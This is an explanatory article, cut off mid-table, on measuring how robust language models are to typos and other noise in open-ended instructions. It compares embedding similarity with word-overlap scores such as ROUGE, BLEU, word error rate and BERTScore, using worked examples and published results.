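# Measuring how robust language models are to noisy open-ended instructions with embedding similarity

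## Why open-ended instructions have no answer key

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is robust to noisy instructions to the extent that its responses keep their meaning and quality when the instructions contain errors, such as misspellings, missing words or stray characters. Researchers mostly test this with exam questions, which have correct answers, so a program can count the mistakes. Many everyday requests have no correct answer. For those, one method converts the model's responses to the clean and noisy versions of an instruction into lists of numbers and calculates how closely the lists align.

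A person might type "wriet a short speach for my managers retirment party". One response might open with a joke about thirty years of bad office coffee and end with a toast. Another might skip the jokes, recall the week the manager stayed late to train a nervous new hire, and thank her for it. The two speeches share few words and make different points, but the guests would be happy with either, so there is no single correct speech.

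Open-ended requests are common, and so are errors in what users type. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used a model to sort 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4, and it classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, had GPT-4 screen 500 real chatbot inputs, and it flagged typos, grammatical mistakes or unrelated content in more than 40% of them.

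### The basic terms

An instruction is any question or task that a person gives the model as text. A closed instruction has a short answer that someone can write down beforehand. *MinosEval* (2025) contrasts closed questions with open-ended ones, whose answers are longer and can be expressed in different ways.

A perturbation is a controlled edit to an instruction, meant to preserve its meaning. For instance, *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) changed "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Evaluane the sentiment". *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit if it neither changes the expected correct answer nor removes information needed to reach it. A request for a retirement speech has no expected correct answer, so we can only check whether the edited request still tells the model what to write.

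A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Greedy decoding, which Flouro and Chadwick (2026) rely on in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls the draw. Near 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. So the same clean instruction, run twice at an ordinary temperature, can produce two different speeches. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) fixes the temperature at 0 so that changes in the answer come from the prompt rather than from random sampling.

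A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model, the encoder, produces from a whole text. Agrawal and colleagues used an encoder that produces 4,096 numbers per text. Encoders are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, as *Re2* (2025) explains. Cosine similarity measures this closeness as a single number, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and plotted the embedded responses in two dimensions. Two clusters stood out, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver", and both metaphors are valid answers.

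### Measuring robustness when there is a key

With an answer key the procedure is short. Run the model on clean questions and mark its answers. Then perturb the questions, run the model again, mark again and subtract:

accuracy drop = accuracy on clean instructions − accuracy on noisy instructions

Wang and colleagues did this with 1,000 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects. They tried five kinds of noise: speech-recognition errors, errors from scanning printed text, grammatical mistakes, typos, and a distracting, unrelated exchange placed before the question. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy fell by between 2.5% and 8.2%, depending on the kind of noise. With the unrelated exchange, it fell by 3.8% when the exchange was in the chat history in the normal format, and by 7.5% when they pasted it directly onto the question.

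The researchers report results at each noise level for Mistral-7B, a small open model, which answered 50.4% of the clean questions correctly. The table shows how its accuracy changed as they added typos. Word error rate here is roughly the share of words that the noise altered.

| Word error rate from typos | Accuracy | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.4% | – |
| 5.3% | 48.8% | 1.6 |
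| 14.7% | 46.7% | 3.7 |
| 25.0% | 44.6% | 5.8 |
| 35.1% | 42.4% | 8.0 |

Agrawal and colleagues use a relative version, the performance drop rate, which is 1 minus noisy accuracy divided by clean accuracy. For the last row, this is 1 − 42.4/50.4, or about 16%. With a thousand questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of around 1.6 points, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence. Mistral-7B lost less accuracy from scanning errors at a word error rate of 35.0% than at 24.7%, probably by chance, but the decline under typos is steady enough to be credible.

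Both models are now outdated, but newer ones show the same kind of loss. Romanou and colleagues found that typos alone lowered the MMLU score of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from late 2025, by roughly 2%. The most damaging word-level edit lowered its average score across six multiple-choice benchmarks by 6.5 points, and lowered that of GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) reports measurable drops for GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks under most types of noise.

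Accuracy drop is a net figure. Out of 1,000 questions, Mistral-7B went from 504 right to 424. That drop of 80 could mean that 80 right answers turned wrong and nothing else changed, or that 200 turned wrong while 120 wrong ones turned right. The drop can even be negative. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) found that two small Gemma models beat their clean scores on a harder version of MMLU after typos were added to the questions. Accuracy drop therefore measures lost quality, not how often the answers changed. The literature tends to treat the two as one. For example, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) describes robustness as the degree to which a model's output "remains stable or correct" under perturbation, although an output can be stable without being correct.

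### Why a written reference does not fill the gap

Why not have someone write a good speech and use that as the key?

Even a short factual question can have correct answers that are missing from the key. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist et al., 2024), a paper on Amazon's testing library, gives the example of asking who lives in the imperial palace in Tokyo. The key lists "the Imperial Family", so a model that answers "the Emperor of Japan" gets no credit under exact matching. Medical questions are harder to score. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) points out that clinically correct responses can differ in wording, order, terminology and level of detail, and that one response may mix correct and incorrect statements. A physician can at least list the facts a medical response must contain, but there is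 no such list for a retirement speech. *DIVERGE* (2026) notes that the space of reasonable answers to open-ended queries may be unbounded, which makes it impractical to collect the valid ones in advance and leaves no key for measuring accuracy.

Whoever writes the reference arbitrarily picks one of many good answers. This is a bigger problem for a robustness test than for an ordinary one, because the choice can determine whether noise appears to help or hurt. Suppose the clean instruction yields the coffee jokes and the noisy instruction yields the story about the new hire. With the same two speeches, noise would appear to hurt if the reference were humorous and to help if it were tender. BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words, have this problem, as does any other comparison with a single text. Several references per instruction would reduce the problem, but they would take writers more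 time and still cover only a small fraction of the possible good speeches.

A vote among readers does not produce an answer key either. For each of 50 prompts, Jiang and colleagues showed ten pairs of responses to 25 people per pair and asked which response was better. The readers often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes spread almost evenly over the options. The average ratings of competing responses were also often similar. Many responses are probably about equally good and people have different favourites, which would explain the disagreement better than careless annotation. *ORCA* (2025) cites a line of research in which disagreement on subjective tasks often reflects genuine ambiguity. A key built from the majority's favourites would mark down responses that a large minority preferred.

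A partial solution is to score only what a program can verify. For open-ended generation, Kodavali and Singh use prompts with checkable demands, such as a fixed number of responses or a ban on commas, and report an average degradation of 2.85%. But their edits here change the demands themselves (two responses become four), so the figure measures how well models follow altered instructions and is little evidence of how they handle typos. The program also checks only the countable part of a response, so a bad speech can pass if it meets its word limit and contains no commas.

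### The clean output as a stand-in

The embedding method does without a correct response. The model's own clean output goes where the reference used to be. Call the clean output *y*, the noisy output *y′* and the reference *r*. With a key, the tester computes

quality(*y*, *r*) − quality(*y′*, *r*)

and without one,

similarity(*y*, *y′*).

The reference has dropped out, and with it the only term that carried any information about what a good response looks like.

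Schwöbel and colleagues described this swap explicitly in 2024. For classification, summarisation and question answering, their library measures how far performance falls under perturbation. For open-ended generation, it measures how much the response itself changes, using word error rate rather than embeddings. Their table of recommended tests lists no accuracy test for open-ended generation.

Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *SCORE*, apply the same logic to questions about natural hazards, where public reference answers are scarce. They reword a question and check that the answer stays consistent. They also change the hazard or place named in the question, in which case the answer should change too. This second test guards against a model that gives one stock answer for every flood and wildfire, which would easily pass the first. Where references do exist, a tester can report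 both the performance drop against them and the consistency between clean and perturbed outputs, as *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) does.

If a model's output on the clean instruction replaces a written reference, nobody has to write anything, and any request can serve as test material, including the ones a company's own users typed last week. But unlike a written reference, the clean output hasn't been judged good by a person. It also differs from model to model, so each model's noisy outputs are compared with a different standard. At temperatures above 0, the clean output is also only one of many the model might have produced.

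### Stability and quality

The score therefore measures stability, not quality. Cosine similarity is symmetric, meaning that the similarity of *y* to *y′* equals the similarity of *y′* to *y*. If typos turned a good speech into a bad one and the score was 0.6, it would also be 0.6 if they had turned the bad speech into the good one.

For the retirement speech, the possibilities look like this:

| | Noisy output is good | Noisy output is bad |
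|---|---|---|
| **Stable** (high output similarity) | Both speeches are warm tributes to the manager | Both speeches congratulate the manager on a new job |
| **Changed** (low output similarity) | The clean speech is a warm tribute, the noisy one a comic toast | The clean speech is a warm tribute, the noisy one a lecture on pension savings |

The score separates the rows, with some error. It does not separate the columns.

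The comic toast is the same case as the river and the weaver, where a different but equally welcome idea gets a lower score. Flouro and Chadwick give an example of answers that are stable but bad, though they reworded questions instead of adding typos. They gave a small model ten rewordings of "What is the largest planet?" before and after removing about a third of its parameters. The full model answered Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, with no answer coming up more than twice. The reduced model answered six times out of ten that the largest planet is the sun, which tripled its agreement score. In the extreme case, a model that replied "Happy to help!" to every instruction, clean or noisy, would score a perfect 1.

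The similarity score is still useful, but high scores are easier to interpret than low ones. If the clean output is good and the similarity is high, the noisy output is probably good too, to the extent that the embedding captures what matters in the text. If the similarity is low, the response changed, and someone has to read both outputs to find out whether the change made it worse. It therefore helps to have people rate the clean outputs first, which is manageable because there are far fewer of them. A test with 200 instructions, five kinds of noise and four strengths of each produces 4,000 noisy outputs but only 200 clean ones, with one run per prompt. Comparisons between models need more care, because a dull model that writes the same speech for every retirement can easily outscore a better model that writes a new one each time.

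## Choosing the instructions and adding the noise

We can only compare the clean and noisy outputs if both instructions ask for the same thing. A tester therefore damages each instruction in a controlled way and then checks that the request survived:

1. Select instructions from several types of task.
2. Choose the kinds of noise, such as typos or missing spaces.
3. Set the amount, usually as a share of the words.
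4. Make several noisy versions of each instruction at each setting, with a fixed random seed.
5. Remove the versions that no longer ask for the same thing.

### Selecting the instructions

Robustness varies with the task, so a test made up entirely of speeches is weak evidence of robustness on travel plans or summaries. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models on six sets of questions, using 24 combinations of wording, added noise and other settings. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative with 95% to 97% accuracy, and gave the same answer under all 24 combinations for 81% to 94% of the reviews. They were less consistent on harder sets, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. All the questions had answer keys, so open-ended tasks may behave differently, but it takes little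 extra work to include both easy and hard tasks and report them separately.

Instruction length also matters, at least under heavy noise. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every character of some maths problems. One model solved 43% of these noisy problems, but only 5% when a long, irrelevant introduction with the same noise came first. Without the noise, the introduction made almost no difference.

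Requests that contain a text to edit or continue are best kept separate from other requests, because the model may copy the noise into its response. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming tasks, models copied the splits into their code, such as "numbe r" for "number", and the code no longer ran. Adding typos to an email also changes the task if the request is to proofread it.

### Kinds of noise

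*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) lists the four edits traditionally used in spelling research: insertion ("speech" becomes "speerch"), deletion ("spech"), substitution ("spwech") and transposition ("speehc"). A tester can also change case, remove punctuation, and merge or split words. The right mix depends on the users. For example, people who write Japanese or Chinese often type sounds that software converts into characters, so a typo can produce a valid but wrong character.

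Speech recognition errors are harder to imitate because they are often real words. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a test in Bangla, uses both actual transcription errors and simulated misspellings, and weights the two equally in its noisy score.

Two studies that both report results for "typos" may have made quite different edits. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, tries to fix this with a free tool that offers 68 named edits in 11 families and applies one per call. Except for edits written by a language model, the same text, edit, settings and seed always produce the same result. Testers can combine two kinds of noise by running one edit after the other, but the order matters. Capitalising "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld". It makes sense to test one kind at a time first, because combinations can be far more damaging. In Romanou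 and colleagues' tests, some pairs of edits lowered one small model's MMLU accuracy by up to about 45%.

### Setting the amount

The request below has twenty words, so 10% is two words, 30% is six and 50% is ten. Each typo replaces one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard.

| Words altered | Instruction |
|---|---|
| None | Write a short speech for my manager's retirement party. She has worked here for thirty years and hates long speeches. |
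| 10% | Write a short speech for my manager's retirememt party. She has worked here for thirty yeats and hates long speeches. |
| 30% | Write a short spwech for my manafer's retirememt party. She has wirked here for thirty yeats and hates lonh speeches. |
| 50% | Write a shirt spwech for my manafer's retirememt party. She has wirked here for thirtu yeats and hares lonh sperches. |

Each version keeps the previous version's typos and adds more. If we chose new words each time, the 30% version might leave intact an important word that the 10% version had misspelled, and the comparison would reflect which words had typos as well as how many.

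Nobody would misread the 10% version. At 50%, "short" has become "shirt" and "hates" has become "hares". Most people would still see that this is a retirement speech, but the request for brevity depended on those words. If the model now writes a ten-minute speech, it is unclear whether the model is fragile or the noise removed the instruction.

Setting noise as a percentage of words also leaves open how much the text changes. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) tested systems that look up documents to answer questions. They put neighbouring-key typos in 10% or 25% of the words, leaving very common words alone. Their sample question, "when does the cannes film festival take place", ends in "take plac" at 10% and "takr place" at 25%. Each version has one altered word, so the two levels can be the same for short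 questions. Romanou and colleagues give each word a one-in-two chance of typos and then each character a further one-in-two chance, so a single word can contain several typos. It is therefore worth recording how many words and letters actually changed.

Romanou and colleagues also keep typos out of equations. Numbers in open-ended instructions should be protected too, because a typo that changes 5 to 6 turns a request for a five-minute speech into a request for a six-minute one, and nobody reading the noisy version could tell.

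One noisy version per setting is too few, because the result depends on which words the typos hit. Perçin and colleagues make five. Someone else can reproduce the same typos by using the same seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. In a large test, the choice of seed has little effect on the average. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) regenerated its noisy exam questions with two more seeds, and mean accuracy changed by at most 0.07 points. Responses to any one instruction can still vary a lot between seeds.

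### What happens as the noise increases

In their LANTERN tests, Kodavali and Singh tested 12 open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on questions in which they had altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. The alterations were typos modelled on mis-hit keys, missing letters or duplicated letters. On MMLU, the models averaged 59.4% on the clean questions. The table gives the average number of percentage points they lost with noise.

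| Kind of noise | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Missing letter | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Duplicated letter | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

All 12 models lost accuracy at every step, under all three kinds of noise. Some lost much more than others. With typos in half the words, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell by 10.6 points and Gemma-7B's by 3.4.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the pattern disappears. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.6% on the clean questions and 30.8% with typos in half the words. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighs the effect of the typos. A simpler explanation is that most of the models were guessing. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and eleven of the twelve models scored between 24% and 34% on the clean questions, so they had little accuracy to lose. The twelfth, Phi-4, scored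 41.3% on the clean questions and did worse under all nine combinations of kind and amount of noise.

The gains of the two small Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, also look like an error. One of them went from 7.4% on clean questions to 22.2% with typos in a tenth of the words. With ten options, guessing gives about 10%, so the clean score was below chance. The clean run probably went wrong, perhaps because the program failed to read the answers. Kodavali and Singh still count both models among the most robust.

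LANTERN reports an average drop of 2.85% on its open-ended part, but that result does not belong in this comparison because LANTERN changed the prompts' requirements, and the automatic checks to match, instead of adding noise. At least one changed prompt also contradicts itself by requiring a response entirely in lowercase and then forbidding lowercase letters.

### Whether the kind of noise matters

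In LANTERN, the type of noise clearly matters. Duplicated letters in half the words degrade performance less than typos in 30% of them, probably because a duplicated letter removes no information. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude the opposite, that different types of perturbation are "largely equivalent". If that were true, a tester would need only one type.

They base this on an analysis of variance, which measures how much of the variation in right and wrong answers each setting explains. No setting explained more than about 0.5%. But most of that variation comes from some questions being harder than others, so even a harmful kind of noise would explain very little. Suppose a model gets 72.5% of clean questions right and 67.5% of noisy ones, with equal numbers of each. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the part due to noise is 0.025² = 0.000625. The noise therefore explains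 only 0.3% of the variation, even though it lowers accuracy by five percentage points.

They also added no typos. They replaced spaces with characters such as tabs, or put random strings of 70 characters around the prompt. Even so, the choice of noise had a statistically significant effect on four of the six sets of questions.

Romanou and colleagues found that some kinds of noise lower scores much more than others. Runs of extra spaces were the most damaging word-level edit for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its score by 6.5 points. Typos lowered it by 4.3 points and spaces around punctuation by only 0.2. The order of the kinds also varies by model. Quotation marks at both ends of the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.6 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9.

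An edit can also seem harmless because it left the text unchanged. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models recognise what a user wants. Typos lowered scores the most, while lowercasing changed them by exactly 0.0 points for each of 28 models, which suggests that the requests were already in lowercase.

Averages can also hide changes. When Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", each model's accuracy barely changed, but around fifty of its answers did. Output similarity would detect such changes, so noise that seems mild in an accuracy test may not be mild by this measure. I think the LANTERN and Brittlebench results are good reason to report each kind of noise separately, but I would not assume that their ranking carries over to open-ended requests.

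### Checking that the request survived

If the noise changes what an instruction asks for, the response should change too. If the model takes "shirt speech" literally and writes about the manager's shirts, the output similarity is low partly because we changed the request.

Kodavali and Singh checked meaning only for the dataset as a whole. The original and noisy questions had nearly the same distribution of word frequencies and spread of embeddings, but neither check compares a question with its own noisy version. Swapping "increase" and "decrease" throughout the dataset, for example, would pass the frequency test but change the meaning of many questions. In a summary on Samsung's research site, Kodavali and Singh write that questions at 50% noise "often become unreadable".

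Human review is the most direct check. Romanou and colleagues had three experts compare original and perturbed questions, with 35 pairs for each benchmark and each of the four riskiest edits. The experts' labels agreed 89% of the time. GPT-5 then judged 2,400 pairs by the same rules and rejected five. The failures had damaged phrases like "greater than" or missing words such as "of" in a quantity.

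That result is surprisingly good for noise that puts typos in about half the words. One reason may be that the reviewers saw the original beside the noisy version, and a garbled word is easy to read once you know what it was. Their criterion was also lenient, since it required only that the correct answer remain correct. For open-ended instructions, it would be better to show reviewers the noisy version alone, ask them what they are being asked to do, and then compare their answer with the original.

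A similarity threshold is an easier way to check that the noise has preserved an instruction's meaning. The tester embeds the original and noisy instructions and rejects any pair whose cosine similarity is too low. Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962 between original and perturbed questions, but a high average does not rule out a few bad failures. Tran compared cosine similarity with a judge model's verdicts on whether two texts meant the same and found a rank correlation of 0.57, which is too weak for a cutoff to replace the judge. Typos also affect encoders, and Perçin and colleagues found that they hurt embedding-based document search more than keyword search. A strict cutoff could therefore discard instructions that are very noisy but still readable and keep the easy ones, which would make the tested model seem more robust than it is.

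**A panel of models** is between the two in cost. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite maths problems and three models from other families solve each rewrite. They kept a rewrite only if every panel model's majority answer matched the known answer. They set a 90% survival threshold in advance, and no kind of rewrite reached it.

| Kind of rewrite | Checked | Confirmed | Survival |
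|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 465 | 410 | 88.2% |
| Distracting detail added | 480 | 394 | 82.1% |
| Names changed | 422 | 326 | 77.3% |
| Moved to another setting | 351 | 260 | 74.1% |

Ishraq and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the panel. On one set of problems, 44 rewrites failed only because one panel model had no clear majority answer. So although up to a quarter of the rewrites failed, fewer may have changed the problem. The table also leaves out typos, which a program added.

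A request for a retirement speech has no known answer for a panel of models to match, so the models would have to judge meaning directly, and their judgments need checking. Tran's judge accepted 74% of word-level edits, which include typos, and all layout edits, though the sample came from only six texts. It also accepted about 15% of the edits that were meant to change the content. For example, it accepted a rewrite that turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". Including some deliberately altered instructions shows how often a judge misses a real change.

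A panel could screen every version, with people reading the rejected ones and a sample of the accepted ones. The tester should then report the share of versions that pass at each noise level. If 98% pass at 10% noise but only 60% pass at 50%, the versions left at 50% are the less distorted ones, and the model will seem more robust to heavy noise than it is.

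## Why word-overlap scores mislead

To measure robustness, the tester scores how closely the model's responses to the clean and noisy instructions agree. Traditional scores count shared words, which works when only one wording is right, as in transcribing a recording. With open-ended requests, a response that contradicts the clean output can score higher than one that paraphrases it.

Suppose a user asks how to take a medicine:

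- Clean output: "Take the tablets with food."
- Noisy output A: "Do not take the tablets with food."
- Noisy output B: "Swallow the pills during a meal."

B gives the same advice as the clean output, and A gives the opposite advice. The calculations below ignore case and punctuation and use the clean output as the reference.

### How the scores work

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts have in common. Precision and recall divide that count by the length of one text or the other, and F1 combines them:

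precision = shared words / words in the noisy output

recall = shared words / words in the clean output

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A has seven words, including all five from the clean output, so its precision is 5/7, its recall is 5/5, and its F1 is 0.83. B shares only the word "the", so its precision is 1/6, its recall is 1/5, and its F1 is 0.18. Some programs report only recall, which would give A a perfect score of 1. According to Schwöbel and colleagues, Amazon's testing library, fmeval, reports only recall when it compares a summary with a reference.

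ROUGE-L uses the same formulas but counts only words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. "It rains today" and "It rains again today" have three such words. A and B each get the same score on ROUGE-L as on ROUGE-1, because A keeps the five words in order and B has only one shared word.

BLEU is a score for machine translation that also looks at phrases. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The usual version, BLEU-4, uses runs of one to four words:

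BLEU-4 = brevity penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the noisy output's n-grams that also occur in the clean output. The brevity penalty is 1 unless the noisy output is shorter than the clean one, in which case it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* and *c* are the word counts of the clean and noisy outputs. Without the penalty, the unfinished response "Take the tablets with" would score 1, because every run of words in it also occurs in the clean output. The penalty lowers the score to 0.78.

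For A, the four precisions are:

| Length of run | Runs in A | Also in the clean output | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 2 words | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 words | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 words | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

Their product is 1/7, and its fourth root is 0.61. B shares no two-word run with the clean output, so *p*₂ and the whole score are 0. Many programs "smooth" such zeros by replacing them with small positive numbers, so the same pair of texts can get different BLEU scores from different programs. BLEU also depends on which text is the reference. With A as the reference and the clean output as the text to be scored, it is 0.67.

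Word error rate counts the edits needed to turn the clean output into the noisy one:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the clean output

Wang, Wei and colleagues used word error rate to measure how much noise they had added to instructions, but it can also compare outputs. A lower rate means the texts are closer in wording. Compared with a five-word reference, output A inserts two words, for a rate of 2/5, or 0.4. Output B replaces four words and inserts one, for a rate of 5/5, or 1.

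| Score | A (opposite advice) | B (same advice) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Word error rate (lower is closer) | 0.40 | 1.00 |

All four scores place the contradiction closer to the clean output. They give "not" no more weight than any other word, and they treat "pills" and "tablets" as completely different. In a longer text, the contradiction would lower the scores even less. If the sentence came from a 200-word leaflet and "do not" were the only change, ROUGE-1 would be above 0.99.

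Sentence embeddings also have trouble with "not", so their main advantage over word counts is with paraphrases like B.

### Reordered sentences

The clean output here is a line from the retirement speech: "For thirty years she has kept this office running." One noisy output rephrases the line, and the other changes its last word.

| Score | "This office has run for thirty years because of her." | "For thirty years she has kept this office waiting." |
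|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Word error rate (lower is closer) | 1.11 | 0.11 |

The second output turns the compliment into an insult, yet it gets much better scores. The rephrased line scores best on ROUGE-1 because that metric ignores word order. That score would rise slightly, to 0.74, if the program first stripped word endings so that "run" matched "running", which fmeval offers as an option.

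Word error rate has no upper limit, and the rephrased line scores above 1. Nine unrelated words would score exactly 1, so by this measure they would be closer to the original than the paraphrase.

Whole speeches are even harder to compare by word overlap. Two good speeches for the same manager may share little beyond words like "the", "for" and "years", which would also appear in a lecture on pension savings. So the tester can't tell from a low overlap whether the model wrote a different speech or something other than a speech. More generally, Vu, Moosavi and Eger (2022) note that BLEU and ROUGE are easy to use but cannot correctly assess rephrased text.

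### Amazon's robustness scores

Amazon nevertheless built its robustness test for open-ended text on word error rate. As Schwöbel and colleagues described fmeval in 2024, the library makes several noisy versions of each prompt, using typos, random capitals or random changes to the spacing. It then averages the word error rates between the clean output *y* and the noisy outputs *y′*₁ to *y′*ₚ:

score = [WER(*y*, *y′*₁) + … + WER(*y*, *y′*ₚ)] / P

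If a model's output changes from "this is a cat" to "this is a dog", one word in four is different, so the rate of changed words is 0.25. The rate would also be 0.25 if the output changed to "this is a feline", which means nearly the same thing as the original.

Bedrock, Amazon's service for building applications with language models, also uses word error rate. AWS's *General text generation for model evaluation in Amazon Bedrock* still listed it as the robustness metric for general text in August 2026. According to AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock*, the service makes about five noisy versions of each prompt. It calls the result a robustness score, although a lower score means the model is more robust.

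Speech recognition has a correct transcript, and its primary metric, word error rate, counts every departure from that transcript as an error. Even there, the score does not capture how close two texts are in meaning, so *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (2022) tries BERTScore as an alternative. For some of fmeval's open-ended prompts, by contrast, the model has to continue a Wikipedia sentence from its first six tokens, and most such sentences have no single correct continuation.

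Even when a prompt has a factual answer, word error rate can penalize a correct response more than a wrong one. For fmeval prompts such as "Berlin is the capital of", Schwöbel and colleagues give "Germany, and is also its most populous city" as a possible response. Suppose the clean output was just "Germany" and the noisy prompt produced this longer response. It adds seven words to a one-word text, so the word error rate is 7. If the noise had changed the answer to "France", the rate would have been only 1. fmeval's separate test of factual knowledge would mark both "Germany" responses correct, because it only checks whether the expected answer appears in the text.

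This also distorts averages, because that one harmless elaboration adds as much to the total as 28 responses with a quarter of their words changed. Anyone using word error rate on open-ended text should therefore look at the median or individual scores as well as the mean, and check whether the clean and noisy outputs have similar lengths.

For tasks with reference answers, such as summarisation, fmeval takes the absolute difference between the clean and noisy scores, so a summary that improves under noise counts against the model as much as one that gets worse by the same amount.

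The Bedrock documentation incorrectly defines F1 as precision divided by recall. By that formula, two texts of equal length would score 1 even if they shared only one word. AWS's *Using prompt datasets and available evaluation dimensions in model evaluation jobs* gives the correct formula, which is the one used above for ROUGE-1.

### Matching words by meaning

Some scores give credit for different words with similar meanings. Schwöbel and colleagues compare three of fmeval's summary scores on a small example with the reference "It is fall."

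| Score | "It is autumn." | "It is summer." |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| METEOR | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| BERTScore | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Both summaries share two of three words with the reference, so word overlap gives the synonym and the wrong season the same score. The paper labels this row ROUGE-2, but matching two words out of three is ROUGE-1. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words, and only one of the two pairs, "it is", matches, so both summaries should score 0.5.

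METEOR is similar to ROUGE-1, but it also strips word endings and matches synonyms from a list, such as "rain" and "drizzle". It separates the two summaries clearly. However, it needs resources for each language, and it misses synonyms that nobody thought to list. It would not help much with A, where every word of the clean output already has an exact match.

BERTScore uses a language model instead of a list. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as comparing each token in one text with each token in the other:

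1. A model from the BERT family gives every token an embedding that depends on the words around it.
2. For each token in the noisy output, the program finds the token in the clean output with the highest cosine similarity. The average of these similarities is the precision.
3. The program does the same in the other direction, starting from the clean output. This average is the recall.
4. F1 combines the two, as before.

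In the tablets example, "pills" would probably pair with "tablets" and "meal" with "food", so B would get credit for words it doesn't share with the clean output. But all of A's tokens except "do" and "not" have an identical match in that output, so A could still score higher than B.

AWS's documentation for fmeval misleadingly describes BERTScore as comparing "sentence embeddings". BERTScore uses a separate embedding for each token, while the embedding method measures output similarity by comparing one embedding for each whole text.

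BERTScore values also tend to fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to separate good matches from bad ones. "It is summer" names the wrong season and still gets 0.93. A loose paraphrase with almost no shared words gets a lower score, 0.9075, in a code example from Lightning AI's *BERTScore*. The two examples may have used different encoders, so their scores may not be directly comparable. Part of the reason for the high scores is that BERTScore compares each token with its best match in the other text, and even unrelated texts usually contain some fairly close matches.

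The narrow range makes changes look small. For summaries, Bedrock reports the change in BERTScore as a percentage of the original score. A drop from 0.98 to 0.93 is about 5%, which sounds minor for a summary that now names the wrong season. One remedy is to rescale the scores so that 0 corresponds to *b*, the average score of unrelated sentences:

rescaled score = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

If *b* were 0.85, then 0.98 would become 0.87 and 0.93 would become 0.53. The rescaled scores are easier to read, but their ranking stays the same, so rescaling cannot correct a pair that BERTScore puts in the wrong order.

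BERTScore may also be less reliable on messy text. Vu and colleagues point out that researchers mostly validate such scores on text similar to the underlying model's training data, and that the scores may be less reliable on noisy text with unfamiliar vocabulary. If a model copies typos from the instruction into its response, BERTScore might treat them as changes in meaning.

### Where word counts are useful

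Word-overlap scores take almost no compute, need no second model, and can be checked by hand. They also register exact changes in wording. If "take 5 mg" becomes "take 50 mg", the word error rate is above 0, and the program can show which number changed. A word error rate of 0 means that the two outputs have the same words in the same order, so nobody has to read them to check whether the meaning changed.

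Counting words sometimes works better than comparing embeddings. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for small models to pick the best of several responses. A model sees a response without its instruction and guesses the instruction. The closer the guess is to the real instruction, the better the response is likely to be. For instance, if the question was which animal symbolises the United States, a response about pandas would lead to a poor guess.

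The researchers tried several ways to compare the guessed instruction with the real one. The table shows how often each led to the right choice among four responses, averaged over four small Qwen3 models.

| Comparison | Accuracy |
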